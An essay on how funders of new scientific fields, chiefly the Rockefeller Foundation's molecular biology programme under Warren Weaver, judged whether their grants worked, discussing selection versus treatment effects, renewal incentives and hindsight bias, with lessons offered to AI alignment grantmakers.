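# How funders who started new scientific fields judged whether their money worked, and what AI alignment grantmakers can learn from them

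## What it means for field-building money to work

Field-building is funding meant to create or enlarge a field of research. It pays for people, tools, meetings and university posts as well as projects. The money comes from patrons, meaning foundations or agencies that pay for research they do not carry out themselves. The Rockefeller Foundation was an early example, and from the 1930s its officers backed work that became molecular biology. ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did much the same for computing in the 1960s. Since about 2015 a handful of funders have tried it for AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

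All of these patrons had to decide within a few years whether to keep funding a field that might take decades to show its worth. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, renews its laboratory grants every three to five years. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li 2022), a survey of the economics of research grants, gives an example of how little a reviewer may see in that time. Researchers funded by the National Science Foundation found a bacterium, *Thermus aquaticus*, in Yellowstone National Park and described it in 1969. A reviewer in 1972 would have had only a paper about a hot-spring microbe to judge. In the late 1980s, Kary Mullis and the Cetus Corporation used the bacterium's enzymes, which keep working across extreme changes of temperature, to develop the polymerase chain reaction, now the standard way of copying DNA.

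The wait for a Nobel Prize is a rougher measure of the delay. Almost half of laureates now wait more than 20 years between discovery and award, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, and in chemistry the wait averaged 30 years over the decade to 2023. Some of that time is spent waiting behind other candidates, so the figures probably overstate how long colleagues took to recognize that the work mattered.

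A funder that cannot wait has to rely on early signals that it can observe within a few years and expects to predict later importance. Funders have used publications, citations, the jobs that students get and the number of newcomers to a field. Azoulay and Li call these signals "surrogate markers", a term from medicine, and warn that scientists will start to produce whatever a funder tracks. Chinese policies that rewarded patents, for example, seem to have led people to patent unimportant work.

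### Success, growth and cause

Whether a funder's grantees did well, whether the field grew, and whether the money caused either are separate questions, though people who praise a funder tend to conflate them. The history of bioethics shows how different these questions are. Muehlhauser (2017) examined that history in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for its own giving on risks from advanced AI.

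The grantees did well. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which the Kennedy Foundation paid to set up in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years, and its early staff wrote two of the most influential documents in the field. The field grew too. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did.

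It is much harder to say whether the money caused the growth. Muehlhauser puts the funding at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. His impression is that the field would have grown far more slowly without the early philanthropists, but he adds that "it's hard to know for sure". The historian Robert Baker, whom he quotes, offers another explanation. The American Medical Association had for decades left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience, so when courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s, they turned to bioethicists. In Europe, doctors faced the same new technologies, but their societies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. This comparison is good evidence that demand mattered, but it doesn't show how much the money did, because the United States had both an unmet need for ethics experts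 and foundations willing to fund them.

The same caution applies to fields that stayed small. Cryonics (freezing the dead in hope of later revival) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom with tiny machines) relied largely on philanthropists for decades, and neither grew much. Muehlhauser suspects that their advocates hurt them by seeking public attention before doing much technical work and by disparaging scientists in neighboring fields. He also allows that the doubtful feasibility of both ideas may fully explain why they stayed small, in which case no funder could have done better.

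Growth, at least, can be measured against a comparison group. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) compared research topics associated with a prizewinning scientist with similar topics. Each was matched with five topics from the same discipline that had kept pace with it for the ten years before the prize on six measures, including papers, citations, newcomers and people who stayed. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing about 40 per cent more papers than their matches and had drawn 37 per cent more newcomers. Differences in NIH funding did not explain the gap in the 2,853 topics where this could be checked. A funder of one of these topics might have wrongly credited its grants with all of that growth. Juries may simply be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and the paper treats the link between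 prizes and growth only as an association. The method also has a limit for field-building, because a field that barely exists has no ten-year history to match.

### Selection and treatment

Judging what a grant caused means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the grant. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), a study of Swiss National Science Foundation grants, estimated how much funded researchers would have published without a grant by looking at similar researchers who did not receive one.

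A made-up case shows why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose a patron picks 100 scientists so able that they would have made 10 major discoveries without its money. With the money, they make 12. Another 100 scientists, of ordinary ability and with no grant, make 2 over the same years.

| What one compares | Arithmetic | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Grantees with ordinary scientists (the naive comparison) | 12 − 2 | 10 |
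| Grantees without the money with ordinary scientists (the selection effect) | 10 − 2 | 8 |
| Grantees with and without the money (the treatment effect) | 12 − 10 | 2 |

In the naive comparison, the patron's money appears to have produced 10 discoveries, but it produced only 2. Those 2 are the treatment effect, the part of the grantees' success that the funding caused. The other 8 are the selection effect, the part that comes from the patron having picked people who would have done well anyway. If the programme cost $100 million, the patron believes each discovery cost $10 million when it cost $50 million. The programme may still be a bargain at $50 million per discovery, but funding it at that price is a different decision. The patron could also widen the gap in the naive comparison, without doing any more good, by picking even better people next time.

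The cleanest remedy is to draw lots among qualified applicants, so that winners and losers differ only by chance. Failing that, Azoulay and Li suggest comparing applicants who scored just above a funding cutoff with those just below it. The remaining option is a matched comparison between grantees and people who did not get the grant but were in the same field, at the same career stage and had similar publications. It works only if no unrecorded trait both influenced the patron's choice and predicted success. That is a strong assumption, because the job of programme officers, the patron's staff who find, choose and follow grants, is to notice promise that records leave out. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) faced this problem in *Incentives and Creativity* when they matched investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes.

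Even if the patron in the example had chosen whom to fund by lot, the difference between 12 discoveries and 10 among 100 people could easily be luck. If each scientist makes at most one discovery, a trial would need roughly 3,800 scientists in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Few new fields have 3,800 people working in them. Azoulay and Li list the need for such large trials, along with the long delays, among the legitimate reasons why funders so seldom run experiments on their own funding.

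The competition itself can also change what the unfunded group does. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes a study of the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of frontier science. Early-career winners went on to do more novel work than rejected applicants, but part of the gap arose because the rejected applicants moved to safer topics, apparently because they planned to apply again. Compared with having no competition, the grants therefore did less for novelty than the gap suggests.

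A grant's effect on a person may also differ from its effect on the field, which matters more for field-building than for ordinary grants. If a grant lets one scientist publish a result just before an unfunded rival, it transforms her record but hardly changes the field. Of the 2 extra discoveries in the example, 1 might have come from somebody else a year later. But comparing individuals can also understate a grant's effect. A grantee who builds an instrument or trains students may enable discoveries in laboratories that never received the patron's money, and the comparison would miss those or even count them for the control group. Azoulay and Li propose comparing whole fields, for example clinical trials in diabetes with those in similar diseases. A patron that has started one new field may have no similar field to compare it with, though.

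### Choosing, renewing and looking back

Funders make judgements at several points in the life of a grant. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) distinguishes between choosing among applicants, managing a running grant (including ending it early) and evaluating past work. A practice that works well at one of these stages may be useless at another.

When choosing whom to fund, a patron has only a proposal and a person's past to go on. A strong track record is a good guide because able people tend to keep doing well. But that also makes the effect of the money harder to judge afterward. The better a patron chooses, the larger the selection effect, and the more a naive comparison of funded and unfunded people overstates what the money did.

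At renewal the patron has early signals and can still act on them. The prospect of renewal also shapes how people work in the meantime. Carnehl and colleagues present a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which a researcher gets a private benefit *v* from holding a grant, bears a cost *κ* if she does the work, has a fundable idea in any later period with probability *λ*, and discounts the future at rate *r*. If the patron renews only people who delivered, she will do the work when

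*λ* ≥ *rκ* / (*v* − *κ*).

With *v* = 3, *κ* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, so even someone who expects only one good idea in twenty periods will work to keep the grant. If the grant is worth only 1.2 to her, the threshold rises to 0.5, and the threat of losing it motivates only people confident enough to expect a good idea at least every other period.

The model assumes the patron can tell whether the researcher worked. In real research, three empty years may mean idleness, bad luck or a hard problem, and a patron that treats them all alike will teach its grantees to avoid hard problems. Manso, another economist whose work Carnehl and colleagues review, showed that when a researcher can choose between a safe project and a risky one, high rewards for early success push her to the safe one. To get the risky work done, the patron must tolerate early failure and reward long-run success.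 A strict renewal rule that deters idleness can therefore also push bold researchers into routine work, which is a poor result in a field that has no established routine yet.

Evaluating a programme in retrospect calls for different tools again. A matched comparison over fifteen years may be the best evidence a funder ever gets about a programme, but it comes too late for the officer who must decide in year three. That officer may learn a great deal from a day in the laboratory, though almost nothing about what the same people would have done without the money. A funder can evaluate its programme rigorously in retrospect only if it kept records of the people it turned down, and Azoulay and Li report that funders do not routinely collect them.

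### Two ways to be wrong

A funder can mistakenly continue a project that will fail or stop one that would have succeeded. Statisticians call the corresponding mistakes Type I and Type II errors. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* (2023) argues that officers at US science agencies are penalized only for grants that look foolish, never for refusing good ones. This happens because a failed project leaves records and expenses, and perhaps a newspaper story, while stopping a project that would have succeeded usually leaves no evidence of the mistake.

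Mario Capecchi's case is an exception, because he ignored his reviewers' advice. In 1980 NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in his application and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into that project, knowing that the grant would end if he had nothing to show after four years. In 1984 the reviewers renewed the grant and wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

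Good Science Project lists more than a dozen stories of scientists who were rejected or discouraged and later succeeded. The list cannot show that reviewers judge badly, because it omits the rejected proposals that would have come to nothing, and the essay calls for a study with a comparison group. Some rejections also did little harm. NIH reviewers gave Leroy Hood's automated DNA sequencer some of the worst scores in the agency's history, but he built it with private money. A 2025 study by Azoulay and Greenblatt, summarised by Franzoni and Veugelers, offers better evidence of a bias towards caution. It found that NIH's standard grants were 4 to 9.5 per cent less likely to be renewed when their early results reflected greater risk-taking.

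How far a patron should lean towards one error or the other depends on the cost of renewal and the value of success. If renewal costs *C* and success would be worth *V*, renewal is worthwhile when the probability that the money makes the difference between success and failure exceeds *C*/*V*. If success is worth fifty times the cost, that threshold is 2 per cent, and about 49 in 50 grants renewed right at the threshold will fail to make that difference. Azoulay and Li make the same point with an imaginary portfolio of 200,000 cancer projects at $1 million apiece. If each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of finding a cure, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent. (They print the odds as 0.00001 per cent, which is a hundred times too small for the result they give.) When another funder is ready to step in, the probability that the money makes the difference is close to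 zero, however good the science.

A grant's failure or fame is therefore weak evidence about whether funding it was a good decision. For each patron, it helps to separate three questions: what it could see at the time, what it decided on that evidence, and how the decision looks in hindsight, after allowing for what would have happened anyway. Letters, officers' diaries and review reports usually show what a patron could see, and budgets show what it decided. The judgment in hindsight is the easiest to get wrong, because historians know the outcome and write far more often about fields that flourished than about those that died.

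## How Rockefeller officers followed their grants, 1932 to 1951

In the 1920s, officers of the Rockefeller philanthropies rarely chose which research to fund, so they had few such choices to judge. They gave universities money for buildings and endowment and let the universities decide how to use it. The historian Robert Kohler gives the figures in *The Management of Science* (1976). The International Education Board, one of several Rockefeller boards, granted $16 million for the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, and only 1.6 per cent of that went directly to research. Two institutions received 98 per cent of what it spent in the United States. A sister board gave American science another $12.2 million, nearly all of it to nine institutions. The policy was to "make the peaks higher", in the expectation that strong universities would serve as models and competition would push weaker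 ones to improve or disappear. When the Rockefeller Foundation supported individuals, through postgraduate fellowships, it let committees of scientists at the National Research Council choose the fellows.

This suited the trustees, mostly conservative men of affairs who feared that grants to particular scientists under a general plan would look like "dictating the course of scientific research". A foundation answered to no voters, and before the First World War its right to influence national institutions had been highly controversial. A trustee could defend a new biology building at Harvard without knowing any biology. The drawback was that the officers learned very little. Nobody at the Foundation had picked the projects in a Rockefeller building, so a chemist's success or failure there could not teach the officers to choose better.

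By the mid-1920s the universities had outgrown this kind of help. Kohler notes in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* that eight private universities had endowments of between $20 million and $69 million. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee and John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s chief counsel, wrote in 1927 that the boards' money could no longer affect the quantity of higher education, only its quality. In 1928 he merged the boards into a single Foundation. Its officers would put research ahead of teaching, individuals ahead of institutions, and agreed projects ahead of unrestricted grants. Wickliffe Rose, who had run the International Education Board and deliberately avoided choosing projects, bitterly opposed the new policy and retired that year.

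After the merger, the Foundation still put two thirds of the $11.9 million it spent on the natural sciences from 1929 to 1932 into capital. Grants to individual researchers came to $368,000, or about 3 per cent.

### The 1933 programme

Warren Weaver, the chairman of the mathematics department at the University of Wisconsin, took over the natural sciences division in 1932. He was open about never having done biological research. He believed that physics and chemistry would advance without special help, that biology lagged behind, and that the tools of the physical sciences could close the gap. These tools included the ultracentrifuge, which spins samples fast enough to separate large molecules by size, and the isotope tracer, an unusually heavy or radioactive form of an atom that an experimenter can follow through the body. Biologists had heard for years that such tools could help them, but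 in Kohler's account it was new for an officer with money to draw up a plan and look for people to carry it out.

Weaver's first proposal, in the autumn of 1932, covered biology, the earth and atmosphere, psychology, and several branches of physics and mathematics. Max Mason, the Foundation's president and Weaver's former colleague, cut it to biology and a little earth science, and the trustees dropped the earth science in 1934. Weaver called the biology program "vital processes", then "experimental biology", and in 1938 coined the name "molecular biology".

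Weaver set out the programme's principles in memoranda that he later quoted in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958*. Until then the boards had mainly looked for leading scientists and institutions, whatever their subject. From 1933 the officers would choose the field first and then look for the best people within it, because the division had only about $2 million a year and would waste it by spreading it too thinly. He also kept a small reserve for unforeseen opportunities, because he thought no group was wise enough to specify a whole programme in advance. A proposal from outside the programme could draw on this reserve only if it was exceptionally good and so unusual that it would set no precedent.

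These exceptions took about 4 per cent of the money between 1932 and 1959. They included Vannevar Bush's mechanical computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a large cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, for the physicist Ernest Lawrence. They also included a number of modest grants for meteorology between 1932 and 1940. Weaver thought American meteorology was ripe for important advances, but he could not persuade the trustees to make it even a minor programme, and he later called it a much less successful venture.

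The whole programme cost $88.3 million from 1932 to the start of 1959. Experimental biology itself received $48.9 million, and Weaver classed nearly half of that, $23.4 million, as basic support for biology as a whole. Most of the remaining programme money went to agriculture, which the division took up in the 1940s, and to virus research. Of the total, 62.5 per cent went to research by scientists in universities and other laboratories, 16.4 per cent to the Foundation's own field work in agriculture and virology, and 13.5 per cent to training. Buildings and endowment, which had absorbed nearly everything in the 1920s, received 7.6 per cent.

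About 1,400 people held fellowships or scholarships in the natural sciences and agriculture over the same period, most of them to train outside their own country. Weaver thought this was probably the safest and best way for a foundation to spend money. Only 36 officers served the programme in those 27 years, so each had to keep track of many people.

### How officers judged progress

The officers usually gave project grants, which Kohler puts at about $6,700 a year, generally for three years. A grant typically paid for applying a physical technique to a biological problem, often with a physicist or chemist working alongside a biologist. Weaver turned to project grants partly because the financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 ruled out the larger grants to institutions he had hoped to rely on. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics.

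An officer therefore committed about $20,000 at first and could review the grant three years later. Good groups could expect more money. The Maize Genetics Cooperation (1934), a network of corn geneticists who shared seed stocks and unpublished data, told its members that the Foundation would support it for five years. One of the members had suggested the idea to "the Rockefeller people". In April 1941 the Cooperation announced another grant.

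The officers traveled between decisions. Frank Blair Hanson, the associate director of the natural sciences programme, kept a diary arranged by visit and interview. One volume, *1941 June 2-December 30* (Hanson, 1941), records tours of laboratories, discussions of research and his impressions of fellowship applicants. That year he also toured American universities to survey their research.

Weaver's note on a visit to Stanford University in February 1941 (Rockefeller Foundation, 1941) gives an idea of what an officer looked for. He wrote that two biologists had turned down offers from other universities without any urging from Stanford, that a former fellow had profited greatly from his fellowship, and that a young biochemist was about to get a faculty post. He then covered the science in a few sentences. Little of the personal information would have appeared in a published paper, but it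 helped him judge whether a group would hold together for another three years.

Weaver also needed other people's opinions, because his programme covered eight disciplines and he had trained in none of them. At first he relied on committees of the National Research Council. As he learned whose judgement to trust, he did more of the choosing himself. He considered setting up six more committees, but only to survey fields and find promising people. In 1938 he proposed two overlapping surveys of biochemistry, one by a biochemist and one by an organic chemist, because the field was so large and so important to the programme. The officers made the decisions with advice from scientists, whereas later federal agencies gave panels of scientists much more say.

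In choosing among fields, the officers asked whether somebody else would pay. Nutrition was growing fast and mattered to the public, but government agencies and drug companies already supported it well, so Weaver funded only the biochemistry of vitamins. Experimental embryology was small and healthy, and he did not try to expand it. Biophysics had no university departments, and able young physicists hesitated to enter a subject with so few permanent jobs. To build it up, the Foundation would have had to endow chairs, construct laboratories and recruit students systematically, which it was unwilling to do in 1938. Weaver preferred biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics, which already had recruits, laboratories and a record of success. This was a sound way to get results soon, but it meant that the programme, now famous for starting a new field, worked mostly by redirecting existing ones.

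Another sign of progress was that other laboratories took up a tool. The Foundation supported Theodor Svedberg's development of the ultracentrifuge in Sweden, then paid for several of the first ones in the United States. By the late 1930s, Kohler writes, a new generation of biochemists knew how to use ultracentrifuges and isotopes, and many of them had come through the Rockefeller programme. This is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the Foundation paid for some of the adoption as well as the invention, but it does show that the tools worked for people other than their inventors.

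Weaver himself applied a harder test, asking whether the programme had changed the course of biology. In 1936 he admitted that a considerable part of the money had only added to the quantity of research. He thought some work would not have happened otherwise, but that the programme had so far changed biology "potentially rather than actually". His best examples included Linus Pauling, who studied chemical bonds, William Astbury, who took X-ray pictures of large biological molecules, and the Copenhagen group that used radioactive isotopes in physiology. Another was the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, whose theory of protein structure turned out to be wrong. The programme also paid for research on "mitogenic radiation", rays that dividing cells supposedly gave off and that other scientists failed to confirm. In 1936 an officer visiting these laboratories could not easily have told which work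 would last.

### George Beadle, from "man to watch" to bread mold

The case of the geneticist George Beadle shows how these methods worked on one person over several years. Rockefeller money reached him before any officer chose him. In 1931 he won a National Research Council fellowship, under a scheme that the Foundation financed. He hoped to use it at Cornell University, where he had just finished his doctorate on corn, but the chairman of the fellowship board insisted that he move, and he went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Beadle (1974) recalls in *Recollections* that he met Boris Ephrussi there, a biologist from Paris who had come on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1933–34. They agreed to gamble up to a year on finding out how genes direct development, and did the work in Ephrussi's Paris laboratory. Caltech continued Beadle's salary of $1,500 for that year, though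 he later concluded that his department head, Thomas Hunt Morgan, had almost certainly paid it himself.

The Paris experiments used fruit flies, whose eyes normally contain a red and a brown pigment. Two mutant strains, vermilion and cinnabar, lack the brown one. Beadle and Ephrussi cut the tiny buds that grow into eyes out of one larva and transplanted them into another. A vermilion bud in a normal larva grew into an eye of normal color, so the host must have supplied something that the bud could not make. A vermilion bud also became normal in a cinnabar host, but a cinnabar bud in a vermilion host did not. The simplest explanation was a chain of two reactions:

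precursor → vermilion-plus substance → cinnabar-plus substance → brown pigment

The vermilion mutation blocked the first reaction and the cinnabar mutation blocked the second. A cinnabar fly could still make the vermilion-plus substance and rescue a vermilion bud, but a vermilion fly made neither substance and could not rescue either kind of bud. Beadle and Ephrussi supposed that each gene controlled the enzyme, a biological catalyst, for its own reaction.

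According to *One gene makes one protein*, on the educational site DNA from the Beginning, Hanson noted in his diary in 1936 that Beadle was a "man to watch". This was a good early judgement, but Hanson was not alone in it. Beadle, still in his early thirties, had worked in two of the best genetics departments in the country, and his new results were attracting attention. He would probably have done well with any funder's money, so the success of a grant made to him at that point likely owed much to selection.

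Beadle moved to Stanford in 1937, and the Foundation supported his work there. Identifying the two substances took five years, according to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of him. For this work he hired Edward Tatum, a 28-year-old biochemist who had been studying the microbes in butter. One professor told Beadle that this subject was "certainly getting hot", Luna recounts in *Twenty-four visits to Stockholm*. Tatum's father, a pharmacologist, told Beadle privately that he worried his son was neither a pure biochemist nor a genuine geneticist and would not find a job in either field. Another young biochemist had already refused to join the group because his three part-time jobs paid slightly better. The Foundation's money may have made a real difference here, since few university departments would have paid for someone who didn't fit into any of them.

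When Weaver called at Stanford in February 1941, he wrote that Beadle and Tatum were "slowly" making progress on a very difficult problem, and that each gene seemed to be about as specific as each enzyme. He came away with a "characteristically fine impression of the group". A funder with strict milestones might have been less patient. The goal since 1937 had been to identify the eye-pigment substances, and a German group led by Adolf Butenandt beat Tatum to the first one by testing known chemical relatives of the amino acid tryptophan. (It was kynurenine, which a man from Beadle's home town in Nebraska had isolated years before.)

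Beadle and Tatum may already have switched from fruit flies to the bread mold *Neurospora*. In a letter to the Rockefeller archives, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1977) pointed out that Weaver's note mentioned only fruit flies, although other information suggested that the pair had made a significant start on the mold several weeks earlier. Lederberg warned that this information might be confusing, and he could find no records from the critical months. If they had made the switch, Weaver, an experienced officer, visited the laboratory during a turning point in modern biology without hearing about it.

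Beadle and Tatum started with known chemicals and looked for mutations that stopped the mold from making them, reversing the earlier approach of starting with a mutation and looking for the unknown chemical behind it. The mold can make almost all the vitamins and amino acids it needs from sugar and a few salts. They damaged its genes with radiation and looked for strains that would grow only if they added a particular vitamin or amino acid. Each such strain pointed to a gene that the mold needed for one step in making that substance. One man could now find in weeks the kind of link between gene and reaction that had taken years to find in flies.

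Beadle wrote to Weaver about it in a letter from Stanford University (1941) dated 28 November. He said that he and Tatum had started the project "some months ago" and enclosed a paper that was about to appear. Since writing it, they had more than doubled their number of mutants, including some that could not make the vitamin nicotinic acid and one that seemed to need an amino acid unknown to chemists. He predicted that the work would also produce reliable ways of measuring vitamins and amino acids. He then asked for advice about Merck, a drug company that had the facilities his group lacked for isolating new vitamins. He wanted to discuss manufacturing rights and patents with Weaver before making any commitment.

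The letter gave Weaver much better evidence than his visit had. The method worked repeatedly, a result was on its way to publication, and chemists outside genetics had a use for it. Beadle had also switched organisms and, it seems, told the officers afterward. A grant that tied him to fruit flies would have made the switch harder.

Beadle then wrote to Hanson at least seven times in 1942 and sent a further progress report in 1943. DNA from the Beginning describes the report as a letter to the Foundation's president, but the recipient was more likely Hanson, whom the site also wrongly calls president. By the time of Hanson's 1943 diary, the programme's focus had narrowed to nutrition. A mold that could be used to measure vitamins suited that focus far better than research on fly eye color would have. Beadle and Tatum shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1958.

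### The trustees' reviews

While the officers followed individual grants, the trustees twice reviewed the whole programme, and both times they argued about what kind of patron the Foundation should be. They approved Weaver's programme in December 1933 and appointed a committee of appraisal at the same meeting. The mood was anxious. The yield on the Foundation's securities had fallen from 6.59 per cent of their book value in 1929 to 4.21 per cent in 1933, and the cost of winding up old commitments was about to peak. Ernest Hopkins, a trustee, said he was "definitely agnostic" about paying for knowledge that might be useful one day, when civilization might not survive that long. He wanted to move much of the money into the study of crime.

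Fosdick chaired the committee and wrote its report. The other two members, James Angell and Walter Stewart, played little part. Fosdick asked a group of outside experts for an opinion on the natural sciences. The group was led by Simon Flexner, the director of the Rockefeller Institute, a separate medical research center that gave its scientists great freedom. Mason had nominated only academic biologists. Kohler suggests that Fosdick chose Flexner because he knew Flexner disliked the programme.

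The experts criticised the programme bluntly. Henry Dakin, a biochemist with a private laboratory, wanted less planning and "more scientific opportunism". William Howell, a retired physiologist, feared for the independence of science but thought the Foundation should set some long-range goals and endow a few strong institutions to pursue them. Flexner argued that the programme would tempt scientists to take up subjects just to get grants. He thought using physical methods on living things was not new, and he found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology and medicine. He also suspected that the officers approved projects because they fitted the scheme, whether or not they were feasible.

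Fosdick told a colleague that he had got very little from these reports. He regarded planned research as a question the Foundation had settled in 1928. But he shared some of the worry, and had already invited Weaver to his house that March to warn him against overselling the programme and backing "bizarre" or "esoteric" projects. In his report, he also conceded Flexner's point about temptation. If a foundation announces an interest in anthropology or astronomy, he wrote, plenty of institutions will develop a zeal for it. This makes it hard to judge field-building by growth, since new applicants may show only that people have heard about the money.

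The adviser who influenced him most was David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee who generally supported Weaver. Edsall saw no reliable evidence yet that large efforts would quickly produce results. He expected knowledge to accumulate slowly and probably prove profoundly important in a few decades, and he advised the Foundation to support promising schemes, even risky ones, without rushing into a grand plan. His forecast turned out to be very good, but nobody could check it for twenty years.

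In December 1934 the trustees asked Weaver to rename his programme, ended support for the earth sciences, forbade larger budgets and large projects, trimmed fellowships outside the favored fields, and abolished the grants that universities could spend as they wished. Each measure was meant to save money, and each gave the officers more control, because the remaining grants were modest and went to projects they picked themselves. The oldest project grants had run for little more than a year, so the committee could hardly have judged the programme by its discoveries.

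The trustees remained uneasy, partly because men with experience in law and business were voting on research they could not assess, with little explanation beforehand. Fosdick became president in 1936 and encouraged franker discussion. In 1937 he moved hormones, nutrition and the biology of sex to the medical sciences division, whose work overlapped with Weaver's, which freed Weaver to concentrate on basic chemistry and genetics.

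In a second review, in 1938, a committee of experts disliked the name "experimental biology" but enthusiastically approved Weaver's programme, policies and procedures, and the trustees were delighted. By then Weaver had five years of results, including the first successes with isotopes. Kohler also writes that Weaver "guided" the committee smoothly, which makes its approval weaker evidence than it sounds. The hostile experts of 1934 had asked sharper questions, which Fosdick largely set aside.

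### What the officers could not have known

Before 1953, a good officer could see which laboratories were using the new instruments, which young scientists other universities were trying to hire, and whether grantees found ways around difficulties. He could also see that Beadle's mold was producing one mutant after another. Several of these signs appeared within three or four years, soon enough to affect a grant's renewal.

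Weaver could not know which line of work would explain heredity. Most biologists in the 1930s expected genes to be made of protein, and strong evidence that they were made of DNA came only in 1944, from Oswald Avery's group at the Rockefeller Institute. Weaver's favorite examples in 1936 mostly involved proteins. Some of that work proved useful for DNA anyway, because Pauling's and Astbury's ideas about the shape of large molecules later helped James Watson and Francis Crick, but no officer could have planned on it. Weaver wrote afterward that the questions biologists were asking in 1958 would not have been sensible, or even possible, in 1932. He also refused to measure what the Foundation's money had achieved.

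An officer also could not know what would have happened to a grantee without the grant. The officers did ask whether other patrons would step in, and the answer eventually changed the programme. After the Second World War, the National Institutes of Health, the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed services began to spend far more on American biology than the Foundation could. From about 1951, Weaver cut project grants in the United States. He gave half a dozen groups large final grants and offered a few outstanding scientists flexible money for five or seven years, which they could use to follow an unexpected lead or hire someone before another grant came through. The Rockefeller Archive Center calls him the architect of the Foundation's exit from experimental biology, which he wanted to replace with agriculture.

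The decision depended on who else was paying, and the field's most famous result came just afterward. On 1 April 1953, Gerard Pomerat, a Foundation officer, visited the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, England. His diary entry for that day, listed in the DNA Learning Center's *Gallery 16*, describes the excitement there over Watson and Crick's work on the structure of DNA.

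## How Rockefeller's success was judged afterwards

The Rockefeller Foundation began to withdraw from American biology about two years before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA. That was the most famous of the advances that opened the molecular age of genetics, which Horowitz, in *George Wells Beadle*, dates to 1941 to 1953. The withdrawal was gradual. Weaver cut project grants in the United States, but the Foundation kept awarding fellowships and supporting biologists abroad, and it funded one group of physicists and microbiologists in the Netherlands until 1957. Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, instead describes a shutdown in 1951, once industry and public research had taken up the work.

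### Leaving biology to other funders

By 1957, public money had changed what a Rockefeller grant could do. In 1932, Weaver's budget of about $2 million a year was a large share of all the money available for US research, according to *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987), a National Academy of Sciences memoir. In the 1957 fiscal year, federal agencies committed $278 million to the life sciences alone, more than five times what the Foundation had put into experimental biology in 27 years.

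Weaver therefore looked for a kind of funding that the agencies did not supply. Under the flexible grants of his last years, a scientist could draw up to about 50 per cent more than the yearly average in any one year, and kept whatever he did not spend. In the Rockefeller Foundation's 1958 report, Weaver quoted a 1953 internal memorandum that compares such money to the small amount of mortar that holds many bricks together.

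When other funders take over a field, people outside the patron's circle have judged it worth paying for. This is better evidence of the field's value than the patron's own opinion, but poor evidence that the patron caused their interest. The physical sciences received nearly two thirds of federal research money in 1957, although the Foundation had mostly stopped funding them in 1933. Weaver attributed this emphasis largely to nuclear physics and defense. Washington was spending heavily on science whether or not a foundation had funded the early work.

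Meteorology, where Weaver admitted he had failed, shows the problem. His grants for it came from the small reserve for exceptions and never added up to a programme. He contrasted this with applied mathematics, another weak American field he supported by exception, where the Foundation paid for several years of work under William Prager at Brown University and Richard Courant at New York University. Weaver thought these grants had helped the country with the technical problems of defense, and that larger and longer support might have done something similar for meteorology.

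He may have been right, but the two cases differed in more than the length of the grants. Courant had already built a world-famous mathematics institute at Göttingen, with Rockefeller help, before he emigrated. American meteorology also flourished anyway. The armed services trained thousands of forecasters during the Second World War, and the military later helped to pay for the first computer forecasts, in 1950. If success meant attracting public money, meteorology succeeded as well as molecular biology did, though the Foundation had built a programme only in molecular biology.

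Public funders can also withdraw. In 1949 Weaver wrote a memorandum proposing that computers could translate languages, which Rees says gave machine translation its original stimulus. The Foundation funded some of the early American work, and the government funded much of the rest. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised that the field would be unproductive for the foreseeable future and suggested that the government support linguistics instead. Weaver's idea would have looked like a failure that year, but people now use machine translation every day.

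Larger funders also leave gaps. In 1981 outside reviewers advised the Foundation to return to molecular biology, this time for plant breeding. It chose rice, one of the world's main foods, which molecular biologists had barely studied despite thirty years of public funding for their field. Nobody had yet made a DNA map of it. The trustees approved a programme in 1984 and expected it to last 10 to 15 years. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, researchers had a DNA map by 1988 and had genetically altered rice by 1990, and more than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part when the programme closed in 2000. By then the Foundation had also sought out national agencies that might take over the funding.

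### Weaver's case against measurement

In the 1958 report, Weaver, who retired in 1959, asked whether the Foundation's money had led to scientific advances that would have been impossible without it. He answered that nobody could know. Each grant was "an experiment without a control", since the same scientist could not also go through the same years without it. The Foundation had usually paid only part of the cost of the work, often a small part, and above all, the scientists had supplied the brains and energy. He concluded that it was "foolish" and improper to measure formally or quantitatively what the money had accomplished.

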